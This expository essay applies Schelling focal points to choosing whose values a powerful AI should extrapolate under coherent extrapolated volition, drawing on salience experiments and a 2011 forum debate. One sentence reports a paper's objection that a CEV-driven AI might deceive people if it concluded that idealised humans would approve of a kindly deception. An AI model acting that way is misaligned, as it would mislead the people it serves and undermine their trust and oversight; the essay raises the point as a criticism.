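# Schelling Points in Choosing an AI's Values: Symmetric and Asymmetric Focal Points

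## The problem of agreeing on an AI's values without talking

A focal point, or Schelling point, is an option that stands out, so people choosing separately can each expect the others to pick it. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Writers on artificial intelligence have applied it to the unsettled question of whose wishes an AI should carry out if it is powerful enough to shape the whole future. A common answer is "everybody's", and one argument for it is that people who had never discussed the question would each arrive at that answer independently.

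In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling posed a puzzle. You have to meet a stranger in New York City on a given day, but neither of you has been told the place or time, and you can't communicate beforehand. Where do you go, and when? Most of the people Schelling asked chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

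Schelling asked the question in New Haven, Connecticut, which probably affected the answers. *Thomas Schelling* (Steelman, 2005), an interview with him, reports that many of his respondents were Yale students. In the 1950s most male students in New England attended men's colleges and most female students attended women's colleges, so couples often met in New York, where all their trains came in to Grand Central. Students he asked in later years almost never answered Grand Central. The puzzle came from a road trip on which Schelling and two college friends briefly lost one another in San Antonio. They spent the afternoon working out, separately and in silence, where they would meet if it happened again in another city. All three settled on the main post office. Each had given his mother a list of cities where he would collect his mail.

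The New York puzzle is a coordination game, in which each player does better by making the same choice as the others. It is hard because there are so many ways to succeed. If both people expect to meet at the Bronx Zoo, both do best by going there, and the same holds for any street corner at any minute of the day. Each of these pairs of choices is a Nash equilibrium, which Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, defines as a prediction of what everyone will do in which each person's part is the best reply to the rest. A game's only equilibrium is the only prediction all the players could rationally share, but when there are thousands, players can't use the definition alone to decide which to expect. Myerson credits Schelling with seeing that anything in the players' surroundings or history that draws their attention to one equilibrium can lead them to expect it,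 and therefore to play it.

The equilibrium people expect may not be a good one. Myerson imagines islanders who meet in pairs each day and are either friendly or aggressive. Two friendly people get 50 each and two aggressive people get 20 each. If only one is friendly, that person gets 0 and the other gets 40. It is an equilibrium for everyone to be friendly, and also for everyone to be aggressive. If custom leads everyone to expect aggression, an islander who alone tries being friendly gets 0 instead of 20.

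Even if both strangers in New York think Grand Central is prominent, each also has to be confident that the other will act on it. That requires each to be confident that the other is confident, and so on. Schelling included this regress in his account of a focal point, which gives each chooser a basis for guessing "what the other expects him to expect to be expected to do". Game theorists call the limiting case common knowledge, in which everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on without end.

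In another of Schelling's puzzles, two parachutists land in the same countryside with identical maps and must find each other. In one variant, A knows where B has landed, B doesn't know where A is, and both know this. Most people in B's position stayed put, and nearly everyone in A's position walked the whole way. B's ignorance saved B the walk, but only because A knew about it.

### Three games

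Payoff tables make it easier to see which situations a focal point can help with. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

Schelling's simplest problem is a case of pure coordination. Two people each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if they name the same side.

| | B: heads | B: tails |
|---|---|---|
| A: heads | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A: tails | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

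There are two equilibria, both players saying heads or both saying tails, and neither player has any reason to prefer one over the other. Of the 42 people Schelling asked, 36 said heads. Two people drawn at random from that group would match about 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for two people tossing coins.

The next kind of game is coordination with a conflict of interest, in which both players still want to match but disagree about which match is best. Textbooks call this the "battle of the sexes", after a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainment. In Schelling's version, the payoffs are in dollars.

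| | B: heads | B: tails |
|---|---|---|
| A: heads | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A: tails | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

He put it to 22 people in A's place and 22 in B's. Sixteen of the A's chose heads, and so did 15 of the B's, although matching on heads paid them less than matching on tails. Heads was still the right choice for a B, given how the A's chose. If everyone had held out for $3, nobody would have won anything. Schelling correctly concluded that the players together did substantially better than chance, but the gain went to the A's. If every A plays every B, they match 58 percent of the time, and the average A earns $1.66 while the average B earns $1.25. Two players choosing at random would also have earned an average of $1.25 each.

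The prisoner's dilemma looks similar but works quite differently. Two suspects sit in separate cells, and each can stay silent or inform on the other. Higher numbers mean a better result for the suspect.

| | B: silent | B: informs |
|---|---|---|
| A: silent | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A: informs | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by informing whatever B does (3 instead of 2 if B stays silent, 1 instead of 0 if B informs), and the same is true for B. The only equilibrium is for both to inform, though both would do better if both stayed silent. A focal point can't help here, because it works by picking out one equilibrium among several and this game has only one. Even a suspect who was certain that the other would stay silent would do better by informing.

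### Coherent extrapolated volition

Much of the argument about focal points and AI values concerns coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces it with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks you for it, but you know the diamond is in box B. If you hand over box A, you have done what Fred said, and he will be disappointed. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wanted box B all along. Extrapolating Fred's volition means working out what he would choose if he knew what you know.

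CEV does this for a whole population. The AI starts with detailed information about the minds of some set of people. It then models what they would want if they knew more, had thought for longer, had become more like the people they wish to be, and had matured together. It acts where these corrected wishes agree and leaves the rest alone. In an example from Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, the AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips because nearly everyone might want to avoid that, but it should stay out of the choice of pizza toppings because people might never agree on the best ones.

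Yudkowsky's sketch considers how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity can block a weak, confused one held by 60 percent. It also requires less agreement to rule something out than to bring something about. The programmers switch on what Yudkowsky calls the "initial dynamic", and the AI replaces it if the extrapolated people would prefer another procedure.

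The extrapolation base is the set of people or other beings whose wishes go into CEV. For Yudkowsky, it is humankind, meaning the people alive at the time. Extrapolation can correct a good deal afterwards. If living humans would, on reflection, want animals or the dead to have a say, CEV can give them one. But somebody has to choose the initial base before CEV has produced any output, and different choices may lead to different futures. This is why the appeal to focal points is made when choosing the base.

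Yudkowsky never offered CEV as a finished design. He described the 2004 text as current as of May, predicted that it would be out of date by late June, and then added a note that it had become outdated in two days. He also warned readers to "beware of things that are fun to argue". The Arbital page advises against making CEV the goal of anyone's first advanced AI, and recommends limited tasks for that AI instead. It suggests CEV as a goal that the members of a project might all accept for their second. In a 2023 note on the same page, Yudkowsky wrote that CEV "probably wasn't a good move" for unenhanced humans to attempt at all, even with a long time to deliberate.

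Recent papers tend to treat CEV as a precursor. *Positive Alignment* (2026) places it among the early attempts to have an AI work out what people would want on reflection, but does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a single coherent endpoint. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that CEV rests entirely on what people would want, so an AI would deceive people if it concluded that idealised humans would approve of some kindly deception. It proposes a fixed floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, with pluralism above that. This still leaves open whose views the pluralism has to accommodate.

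### Whose volition?

In October 2011 a contributor to LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, took up the question of the base under the pen name Phlebas. Phlebas (2011), in *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, counted four ways to proceed:

1. a single CEV that takes in every human being and settles the outcome for everyone;
2. a separate CEV for each person;
3. a single CEV built from one person, which settles the outcome for everyone;
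4. a single CEV built from a chosen subset of people, which again settles the outcome for everyone.

Phlebas quickly dropped two of these. With a separate CEV for each person, nobody could improve the general procedure without violating somebody's individual CEV, which defeats the purpose of an initial dynamic that can rewrite itself. With one person in charge, that person might be a psychopath, a risk that shrinks as the group grows. The main comparison was between all of humankind and a chosen subset. Phlebas preferred the subset and compared the two on six criteria, starting with whether each was a Schelling point.

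Phlebas gave full marks to all of humankind as an answer people would reach without communicating. Phlebas then asked readers to say quickly which group they would choose if they had to pick a particular one. Phlebas's own first thought was "Nobel Prize winners", perhaps without the Peace Prize, and Phlebas suspected that this was a Schelling point too. The AI's own programmers would seem too arbitrary a group to attract support.

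The two claims can both be true, because they answer different questions. "Everyone" may be the obvious answer to "whose wishes should count?", and laureates may be the obvious answer to "which small group?", a question that arises only for people who have already given up on everyone. Phlebas made the second claim with roughly that condition attached, but on slight evidence. Schelling had asked around forty people, whereas Phlebas explained in the discussion under the essay that laureates had been the first suitable group to come to mind, and that this suggested a Schelling point insofar as Phlebas resembled other people.

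Yudkowsky has also made the claim about humankind. The Arbital page calls extrapolating everyone's wishes "the obvious Schelling point" for people who cannot persuade one another to favour any one person's. A commenter there listed five rival ways of assigning weight, including weighting people by their present influence and giving weight to everyone who has ever lived, and doubted that any of them was a strong Schelling point.

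One of Phlebas's readers restated the problem as a true coordination game. Benevolent aliens ask humanity to name its moral spokesman, who may be an individual or a group of fewer than a thousand. Everyone votes alone, and the aliens kill anyone who did not vote for the winner. The reader expected the Pope and the Dalai Lama to get the most votes, at least in the West. Another replied that hardly any Westerner facing death would think of the Dalai Lama, and voted for the Pope, reasoning that Roman Catholics are the largest religious group. Living Nobel laureates were few enough to qualify as a group, but the people who said how they would vote chose the Pope. One of them was unsure about wanting to live in a world based on the Pope's extrapolated wishes.

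One reader asked why anyone would analyse the design of an AI as a coordination game. Phlebas conceded that it was not one and added an apology to the essay for using the term loosely. Another reader compared extrapolating the values of one's favourite group to defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, and wondered whether "everyone" should be called a "symmetric" Schelling point.

Nobody in the exchange had said what makes a choice natural. One person thought of Nobel laureates within seconds, while others thought of the Pope once they had to guess how strangers would vote, so asking what comes to mind first and asking what strangers would pick can give different answers. It is also unclear how much it matters that choosing "everyone" gives each living person equal standing while choosing laureates or popes does not, or whether the people left out would accept a choice just because they could predict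 it. Grand Central was obvious to Yale students in the 1950s but to almost none of the students Schelling asked later. An answer that seems obvious on an English-language web forum has to stand out to about eight billion people, most of whom have never heard of the question.

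## What makes an option stand out, and why that is a reason to choose it

Economists who study coordination measure separately which option first comes to mind and which one people expect strangers to pick. For Phlebas, Nobel laureates came to mind first.

An option has primary salience if it tends to come to mind, or if people tend to pick it, when they have nothing to gain by matching. It has secondary salience if people tend to pick it when guessing what others would pick. Matching differs from guessing because the other person is also trying to match you. If a researcher asks you to name a flower, you might say "foxglove" because you like foxgloves. If you can win a prize by guessing how a stranger answered the same question, you probably say "rose". If you and the stranger win only by giving the same answer, the stranger's taste in flowers matters much less than what the stranger expects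 you to say.

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, compared free picking with matching. They told some people to answer a list of questions however they wished. They told others that each had a random partner in the room, whose identity they would never learn, and that the aim was to give the same answer as the partner. The table gives the most common answers to four of the questions, with the percentage of people who gave each, as Geurts (2015) reports them in *Common salience*.

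| Question | Picking freely | Trying to match |
|---|---|---|
| Any flower | rose (35.2), daffodil (13.6), daisy (10.2), tulip (9.1) | rose (66.7), daisy (13.3), daffodil (6.7) |
| Any colour | blue (38.6), red (33.0), green (12.5) | red (58.9), blue (27.8) |
| Any year | 1971 (8.0), 1990 (6.8), 2000 (6.8), 1968 (5.7) | 1990 (61.1), 2000 (11.1), 1969 (5.6) |
| Any positive number | 7 (11.4), 2 (10.2), 10 (5.7), 1 (4.5) | 1 (40.0), 7 (14.4), 10 (13.3), 2 (11.1) |

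Roses were the most common flower when people picked freely, and even more people chose them when trying to match others. Secondary salience could explain this, since people may have correctly guessed that roses were popular. The colours are harder to explain this way. Blue was the most common free pick, but someone who wrote "blue" for that reason would have matched about half as many people as someone who wrote "red".

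The change was largest for years. Two people picking freely would have agreed on a year less than one time in ten, compared with nearly four times in ten for two people trying to match. Most of those trying to match wrote 1990, presumably the year of the experiment, and none wrote 1971, which may have been the year many of them were born.

Hardly anyone writes down 1 when any number will do, and it seems unlikely that 40 percent of the matchers believed otherwise. They were probably looking for a number that a simple rule would pick out, such as "the first one", rather than a number people like. They could also have misjudged which numbers people like, so experimenters often test for this by also paying people to guess what others pick when no one is trying to match.

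### How an option comes to stand out

The philosopher David Lewis took up Schelling's idea in *Convention* (1969). In a passage that Gilbert (1989) quotes in *Rationality and Salience*, Lewis says that the salient option need only be unique in some way that people will notice and expect each other to notice, even if it is uniquely bad. Gilbert points out that several options might pass this test at once, each in its own way. She therefore calls an option salient only if it stands out from all the rest for everyone involved and this is common knowledge.

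Some options stand out because they are widely known or near the top of a natural ranking, as Everest is among mountains. Others stand out because they differ from the rest, like a single city in a list of people. Precedent can also make an option stand out. Two friends who have always had lunch together at McDonald's will look for each other there and not at Wendy's. Simplicity can have the same effect, which helps explain why many people choose 1 when trying to pick the same number as someone else, and noon when Schelling asks them to pick a meeting time.

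Whether an option has any of these features depends on how people describe it. In *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024) gave students three cards and paid them $5 if they chose the same card as an unseen partner. One set read James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce and Tianjin. Tianjin stands out as the only Chinese city among American presidents, but Buchanan comes first alphabetically by surname, and Franklin Pierce comes first by the first letter on the card. Students also shuffled their cards for 15 seconds so that they couldn't coordinate on a position, such as the middle card. Another set read Abraham Lincoln, George Washington and Shanghai. The cards included first names because Lincoln and Washington are also cities, and Shanghai would not be the odd one out among cities.

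The economist Michael Bacharach built this dependence into his variable frame theory, in which people choose among the options that their concepts allow them to describe. Two players who have never heard of Buchanan, Pierce or Tianjin see three strange names on the cards, and they match one time in three. Someone who recognises the names can think of "take the city" and "take a president". If both players take the city, they always match, but if both take a president, they match only half the time, because there are two presidents. Taking the city is better for both of them, but only if both have sorted the cards in the same way. In a related theory by Robert Sugden, who co-authored the 1994 experiment, players choose a rule for reading the labels and then follow it to an option.

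Changing the list can also change which option stands out. Gilbert notes that if a loudspeaker has just mentioned one of several colours, that colour is the natural choice. If there are only two colours, both stand out, one because it was mentioned and the other because it wasn't. Gneezy and Rottenstreich describe an earlier experiment in which people tried to match on a car manufacturer. When they had to choose from Ferrari, Ford, Mercedes, BMW and Honda, the most common choice was Ferrari. When they could name any manufacturer, it was Ford. Ferrari's racing history may set it apart from the other four, but not from every other carmaker. The question "Whose wishes should the AI start from?" is also open-ended until somebody draws up a shortlist, and a group that stands out on one shortlist may not stand out on another.

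### Why standing out is not yet a reason

Gilbert imagines two strangers, Sally Brown and Joe Smith, whose kidnapper has put them in separate cells. Each has a red, a blue, a yellow and a purple button, and must press one at 12:15. If they press the same colour they go free, and otherwise both die. While they wait, the kidnapper plays them the radio. Both hear that it is the President's birthday, that the President's favourite colour is red, and that at the party the tablecloths, the waiters' jackets and all the food will be red.

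Most people would press red, but Gilbert asks whether they would have a reason to. She supposes that Sally and Joe reason perfectly, that both want to live, that red stands out for both of them, that all of this is common knowledge, and that they know nothing else relevant. Sally should press red if Joe will, and Joe should press red if Sally will. So when Sally tries to work out what Joe will do, she finds that he is trying to work out what she will do, and neither ever reaches a fact that favours red.

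Probabilities don't help Sally here. She should press red if Joe is more likely to press red than any other colour, but she has no grounds yet for thinking that he is. Remembering that people usually go for the obvious choice would be enough for her to decide, but Gilbert has excluded such knowledge of human behaviour to see what reasoning can achieve without it.

In a variation, the radio announces that Sally and Joe are both phobic about red and will avoid it no matter what. Red now stands out more than ever, but it is the one colour that neither of them should press. If salience were in itself a reason for choosing, it would give them some reason to press red, and Gilbert finds it hard to believe that it does.

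The philosopher Jane Heal argued that Sally and Joe do have a reason, because choosing what stands out is the only way of coordinating, or at least the easiest and most reliable. Gilbert replies that pressing purple would work just as well if they both did it. Red is more reliable than purple only if people tend to press it, and Sally and Joe don't know that they do.

David Gauthier, another philosopher, proposed that they simplify the problem by each treating it as a choice between pressing the colour that stands out and pressing one at random. With four colours, their chances of going free are as follows.

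| | Joe: red | Joe: random colour |
|---|---|---|
| Sally: red | 1 | 1/4 |
| Sally: random colour | 1/4 | 1/4 |

In this table, pressing red is never worse for Sally, and it is much better if Joe presses red too. But the table leaves out the possibility that Joe deliberately presses blue, in which case Sally would kill them both by pressing red. Sally has reason to see the problem Gauthier's way only if Joe does too, so, as Gilbert says, the original difficulty recurs in choosing how to see the problem.

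Gilbert concludes that people who choose the salient option are not acting on reason alone. They probably feel a pull towards whatever obviously stands out to everyone. This pull is useful if the people around you share it, so it may have evolved. Once people have it, following it is consistent with reason. If I feel drawn to red and know that you are the same kind of creature, I have every reason to follow that feeling.

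Lewis had made the weaker suggestion that each person need only believe the others will choose the salient option as a last resort. Everybody would then have a good reason to choose it, even if nobody felt any pull toward it. Gilbert finds this possible but disturbing, because everyone would be acting on reasons while believing that everyone else was acting on impulse. In an informal experiment she ran, one participant did explain his choice by other people's "suggestibility".

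Schönherr (2021), in *Salience reasoning in coordination games*, argues that thinking about what the other person expects can do harm. In his example, you and I are friends who always have lunch at McDonald's. From our past lunches alone, I can predict that you will go there today. But if I also know that you are predicting my movements in the same way, then I know that where you go depends on where you expect me to be, so I should base my prediction on your expectation instead of our past lunches. Schönherr compares this to a chair that looks red. Its look is normally a reason to think that it is red, but not after you learn that a red lamp is shining on it. If we both reason like this, neither of us can use our past lunches to predict the other, and we have no other basis for a prediction. Schönherr advises predicting from precedent while suspending judgement about what the other person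 expects.

The lamp may not be a fair comparison, because it breaks the connection between the chair's colour and how it looks, whereas your expecting me at McDonald's makes you more likely to go there, as you always have. Schönherr's players are also idealised, since they reason without limit and each knows that the other does. Geurts similarly thinks that Gilbert's standard of rationality is too strict, because people's reasoning has limits and it is entirely rational for them to take each other's limits into account.

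### Level-k reasoning and team reasoning

Economists have two main theories of how people get out of the regress. The theories are easiest to compare in a game where they lead to different choices, such as Gneezy and Rottenstreich's game with the cards Abraham Lincoln, George Washington and Tianjin. When students picked a card with nothing at stake, 42 percent chose Lincoln, 31 percent Washington and 27 percent Tianjin.

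In level-k reasoning, also called cognitive hierarchy reasoning, each player responds to a guess about players who think less far ahead.

1. A level-0 player doesn't think about the partner and takes whichever card appeals. Lincoln is the likeliest.
2. A level-1 player expects a level-0 partner. Taking Lincoln gives a 42 percent chance of matching, against 31 for Washington and 27 for Tianjin, so this player takes Lincoln.
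3. A level-2 player expects a level-1 partner, who will take Lincoln, and therefore takes Lincoln too.
4. Every higher level arrives at Lincoln by the same step.

In team reasoning, each player asks which rule would serve both players if both followed it, and then does their part.

1. If both of us follow the rule "take the card you like", we match about a third of the time, going by the students' free picks.
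2. If both follow "take a president", we match half the time.
3. If both follow "take the card that is different from the others", we match whenever we agree on which card that is.
4. The last rule is the best of these, so I take Tianjin and trust you to do the same.

In level-k reasoning, the regress stops because the level-0 player doesn't reason. Salience gives the level-1 player a reason to choose an option because it is evidence of what the level-0 player will do, the kind of knowledge about human behaviour that Gilbert's Sally and Joe lack. The theory has the same oddity that Gilbert saw in Lewis's suggestion. Every player above the bottom level believes that their partner thinks less far ahead, so when two of them meet, at least one is mistaken. The theory also fits some of the 1994 answers badly. If level-0 players are the people who picked freely, a level-1 player trying to match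 on a number should have written 7, but the most common answer was 1.

Team reasoning stops the regress by replacing the question "what should I do, given what you will do?" with "what should we do?" That question has a definite answer when one rule is better than the rest. But Gilbert's reply to Gauthier applies here too, since I have reason to ask what we should do only if you are asking it as well. A team reasoner who picks Tianjin wins nothing if their partner is a level-1 player who picks Lincoln. Team reasoning is therefore better understood as a different way of deciding than as a consequence of individual rationality. Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2006), in *The Nature of Salience Revisited*, call it a non-standard form of reasoning.

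Bardsley and colleagues ran two experiments to decide between the theories. One supported cognitive hierarchy reasoning and the other team reasoning. They also gave participants questionnaires, and concluded that people reason differently in different contexts. In the version they published later, Dutch participants leaned towards team reasoning and English ones towards following salience.

### Famous presidents and obscure ones

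In the game with Lincoln, Washington and Tianjin, 40 percent of the students who tried to match took Washington, 37 percent Lincoln and 22 percent Tianjin. Two of them therefore matched about as often as they would have by choosing at random, which neither theory would lead you to hope for. This was one of four games that Gneezy and Rottenstreich ran with undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego. Each set of cards had two presidents and a Chinese city, and they varied whether the presidents and the city were famous.

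The experimenters gave different groups of students different tasks. One group tried to pick the same card as each other. Students in another group picked any card they liked, then won $5 if they correctly guessed a partner's pick. In a third task, one student said which card was different from the others, and the experimenters then paid pairs of new students if both chose that card. The table shows the percentage who chose the city in each task. The last column is an index of how well the students who tried to match would have done.

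| Cards | Picked freely | Guessed a partner's pick | Tried to match | Looked for the different card | c* when matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan, Pierce, Tianjin | 48 | 46 | 64 | 87 | 1.41 |
| Lincoln, Washington, Shanghai | 40 | 51 | 38 | 92 | 0.98 |
| Lincoln, Washington, Tianjin | 27 | 16 | 22 | 80 | 1.03 |
| Buchanan, Pierce, Shanghai | 71 | 76 | 74 | 94 | 1.75 |

The normalised coordination index, c*, measures how many times more often people match than they would by chance. Suppose n people choose among A options, and m of them choose a particular option. The matching rate is the chance that two different people drawn at random from the group made the same choice. It equals the sum of m(m − 1) over all the options, divided by n(n − 1). People choosing at random would match with a chance of 1/A, so c* is the matching rate multiplied by A.

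For Buchanan, Pierce and Tianjin there were 75 players. The percentages correspond to 48 people choosing Tianjin, 16 choosing Buchanan and 11 choosing Pierce.

- Ways of drawing two people who match: 48 × 47 + 16 × 15 + 11 × 10 = 2,606
- Ways of drawing any two people: 75 × 74 = 5,550
- Matching rate: 2,606 / 5,550 = 0.47
- c* = 3 × 0.47 = 1.41

A value of 1 means people did no better than chance, and with three cards the highest possible value is 3. The 75 players matched 47 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance.

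With Lincoln, Washington and Shanghai, c* was 0.98. The students could see that Shanghai was the odd one out, since 92 percent chose it when looking for the different card. Pairs in that task would have matched 87 percent of the time. Pairs who were trying to match could have used the same rule, but they matched 33 percent of the time.

Gneezy and Rottenstreich conclude that famous options interfere with team reasoning. When none of the cards is famous, many people look for a rule that singles out one card. When at least one is famous, they choose by fame, even if two or three cards are equally famous. In the matching task without famous options, 64 percent of students chose Tianjin, but this is only limited evidence that they were looking for such a rule. Since 48 percent took Tianjin when picking freely, level-k reasoning also leads to Tianjin. The case for team reasoning therefore rests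 on the rise from 46 percent in the guessing task to 64 percent in the matching task. In the Shanghai game, both theories seem to recommend Shanghai, since about half of the students guessed that their partner had picked it, yet only 38 percent chose it.

The same thing happened with photographs of three women and one man. Of those trying to match, 57 percent chose the man when all four were strangers, and 35 percent did when all four were celebrities. When an unknown man appeared beside Jennifer Lawrence, Scarlett Johansson and Mila Kunis, 25 percent chose him, the share expected by chance, although 75 percent of the students who were looking for the different picture did. This also counts against Bacharach's theory, since "take the man" would have singled out one picture, while fame left three to choose from. When the man was the only celebrity, 90 percent chose him.

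A small pilot with American Airlines, United Airlines and jetBlue makes it less likely that people chose the famous options because they liked them rather than because they were famous. The students had no strong feelings about any of the three airlines. Eighty-two percent picked jetBlue as the different one, but only 20 percent chose it when trying to match, and the rest split evenly between American and United.

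Practice helped students match only when the options stayed the same. Groups of students played seven rounds, each time with a new partner, and after each round they saw how everyone in the room had chosen. Some groups chose among Jennifer Lawrence, Scarlett Johansson and Adam Driver in every round. Their median matching rate rose from 37 to 85 percent as students moved to whichever name had been most common at the start. The share choosing Driver, the odd one out, fell from 22 to 13 percent. Other groups saw a new set each round, such as Honda, Toyota and the Pacific Ocean, and their median matching rate fell from 42 percent in the first round to 34 percent in the last.

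All of these players had identical interests, and unequal payoffs can make matching even harder. The results are a reason for caution when a list of options for choosing an AI's values contains famous names. Suppose the list were Nobel laureates, popes, heads of state and everyone alive. "Everyone alive" is the only entry that leaves nobody out. Most people could probably say so if asked which entry was different, but they might not choose it when trying to match strangers.

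### Popular, best, customary and simple options

A focal point need not be the most popular option. When Mehta and colleagues let people choose a color freely, blue was more popular than red, but red was the better choice for anyone trying to match others. A survey of whose values people would like an AI to have would measure something closer to primary salience. To find a focal point, a researcher would have to ask people to match one another's answers, and preferably reward them for succeeding.

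The option that stands out need not be the best one. Suppose two people can match on A, B or C, and each gets $10 for matching on A or B and $9 for matching on C. If nothing distinguishes A from B, two people who both aim for $10 will match half the time and average $5 each. If both choose C, they get $9 every time. C is the sensible choice for both because it stands out as the worst of the three. In *Rationality, coordination, and convention* (1990), Gilbert goes further and argues that purely rational players will not necessarily reach even the outcome they all most prefer. Each would still need grounds for expecting the others to aim for it. We therefore need separate arguments to show that a population is a good source of values and that people would converge on it.

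Conventions are easy to confuse with focal points because they often begin as focal points. Sugden's *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* discusses how salience helps conventions to emerge, and traces many of the key ideas to David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). A convention applies to a situation that keeps recurring in a population, like meeting other cars on the road, and people follow it because they have seen others follow it. A focal point can work the first time, among people who have never played together. The students who played seven rounds with the same three names formed a convention. A group that leaned towards Jennifer Lawrence in the first round typically chose her almost unanimously by the seventh. People choosing the starting point for a powerful AI might not have repeated rounds in which to form a convention.

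Gilbert argues in the same 1990 paper that even a successful precedent doesn't solve the problem for purely rational players. She suggests that they may need commitments of the kind that agreements create. People who can make agreements need a focal point much less, although one may still help them decide what to agree on.

A simple description doesn't make an option focal unless people expect one another to use the same description. Options with simple descriptions are sometimes called "low-entropy" because they take little information to state, but strictly, entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. When a focal point works, the distribution of people's choices has low entropy, and a short description doesn't guarantee that. With Franklin Pierce, James Buchanan and Tianjin, for example, "the longest name", "the shortest name" and "the first surname in the alphabet" are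 all short descriptions, but each picks out a different card. Among the matchers in 1994, five times as many wrote 1990 as wrote 2000, although 2000 is the rounder number.

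## Symmetric and asymmetric focal points

In the discussion under *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, the reader who compared favouring one's own group to defecting in a prisoner's dilemma first criticised the choice of Nobel laureates. This reader wrote that the science prizes are roughly an award for Western academic achievement, and so a poor basis for worldwide agreement. The reader also saw an inconsistency in Phlebas calling all of humankind the answer people would reach without communicating, then arguing for a different answer. If Phlebas didn't pick all of humankind, the reader reasoned, then not everyone tends to pick it, so perhaps it was a "symmetric Shelling point" [sic] rather than a Schelling point.

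The reader put this as a question without defining the term, and Phlebas's reply didn't mention it. Phlebas instead discussed the prisoner's dilemma, and agreed that the dilemma would count in favour of all humankind if other teams were likely to be building an AI at the same time. The reader named five projects already under way in 2011. Phlebas answered that the projects would have to be at a similarly advanced stage, but accepted the point.

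Adding an adjective to "focal point" doesn't remove the inconsistency. If people who are trying to match one another wouldn't pick an option, it isn't a focal point, however evenly it treats them. Even treatment and prominence are separate properties. Two strangers trying to meet in New York wouldn't think of going to a park bench halfway between their hotels, though it would be equally convenient for both. But they could meet at Grand Central, even if it were a two-minute walk for one and an hour's walk for the other.

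### Four meanings of "symmetric"

Economists often call a game "symmetric" when each match pays the players equally. A game in which players win equal prizes for naming the same side of a coin is symmetric in this sense, but Schelling's version, with prizes of $3 and $2, is not.

*Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2017) avoids this usage because the unequal version is symmetric in another way. It is a battle of the sexes, a game that stays the same when its players and strategies are renamed. If A and B swap names, and heads and tails do too, the player who earned $3 on heads is now called B and earns $3 on tails, as B did before. Both players are in the same position, since each has one match worth $3 and one worth $2. For any argument A could give for heads, B could give a matching one for tails, so the payoffs alone don't determine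 which side they should choose. The paper therefore classifies these games by whether the players' interests conflict.

Real players know more about a game than its payoffs. For example, they know that people say "heads or tails" in that order and list A before B. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2008) build such differences into a formal theory. They represent the information in a frame (the way a game looks to its players) by a "symmetry structure", which is roughly a record of which players and strategies seem interchangeable. A focal point has to be consistent with this structure, so it can't depend on a distinction the players can't draw. Several symmetry structures can fit the same payoffs. They form a lattice, an ordering in which any two structures have a closest common refinement and a closest common simplification. To get from a structure to a choice, players also need a general norm that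 isn't specific to the game. "Take whatever comes first" might be such a norm.

In this theory, a focal point can respect the symmetry structure and still pay one player more than the other. Heads is such a focal point in Schelling's unequal game if everybody knows that heads comes first, even though it pays A more.

Whether an option treats people alike matters more when they are choosing an AI's values. A focal point is symmetric if the choosers could trade places without changing how it treats any of them. It is asymmetric if it stands out to everyone but favours some choosers over others.

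In a coin game, an option gives people money. Heads is an asymmetric focal point in Schelling's unequal version because A would get a dollar less if the players traded places. The choice of an extrapolation base determines who is included and with what weight. If the base is everyone alive, trading places changes nothing for either chooser, but if it is A's friends, trading places puts B in the base and leaves A out.

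"Symmetric" can also describe a rule that gives the same result no matter who follows it, such as "start from everyone alive" or "start from the Nobel laureates". "Start from my own group" is a self-referring rule, which everyone can follow but whose result depends on who follows it. People who need to make the same choice therefore can't use it, though it can look fair because its followers claim nothing for themselves that they would deny to others.

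### Two projects and three populations

Suppose two projects, A and B, are each about to switch on a powerful AI and must choose an extrapolation base without communicating with the other. Each project has a group of people whose wishes it would most like to see carried out. If the projects choose the same base, their AIs work together; otherwise, the AIs interfere with each other and neither project achieves anything. The numbers in this table are invented, and A's payoff again comes first.

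| | B: A's circle | B: B's circle | B: everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: A's circle | 10, 5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A: B's circle | 0, 0 | 5, 10 | 0, 0 |
| A: everyone | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 8, 8 |

All three matches are equilibria. For example, if B expects A to choose A's circle, B gets 5 by choosing it too and nothing by choosing anything else. The game as a whole stays the same when the players swap places, because their positions mirror each other, but "everyone" is the only match that does. After the swap, A's circle gives A 5 instead of 10 and B's circle gives A 10 instead of 5, while "everyone" still gives each player 8.

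This isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because if A expects B to choose everyone, A loses 8 by choosing its own circle. For the 2011 reader's comparison to hold, A would have to gain by doing so, perhaps because its AI could impose the wishes of A's circle while B's AI was still serving everyone. If A got more than 8 that way, and also did better by favouring its own circle when B favoured its own, then A would favour its own circle whatever it expected of B, and no focal point could prevent that. Which table is more realistic depends on what happens when two projects choose differently.

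Several people in the 2011 discussion reasoned in a self-referring way. One, writing out an inner monologue, first asked whose volition to extrapolate and answered "MY one, tautologically". Another saw no reason for an AI's creators to start from anyone but themselves, except as far as politics required. A third thought an AI extrapolating only one's own volition was obviously preferable, and supported including others as a way to cooperate with people whose preferences were not too different. Anyone else could state these preferences in the same words. The next table shows what happens when both projects follow the same rule.

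| Rule that both follow | A picks | B picks | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| My own circle | A's circle | B's circle | 0, 0 |
| The other project's circle | B's circle | A's circle | 0, 0 |
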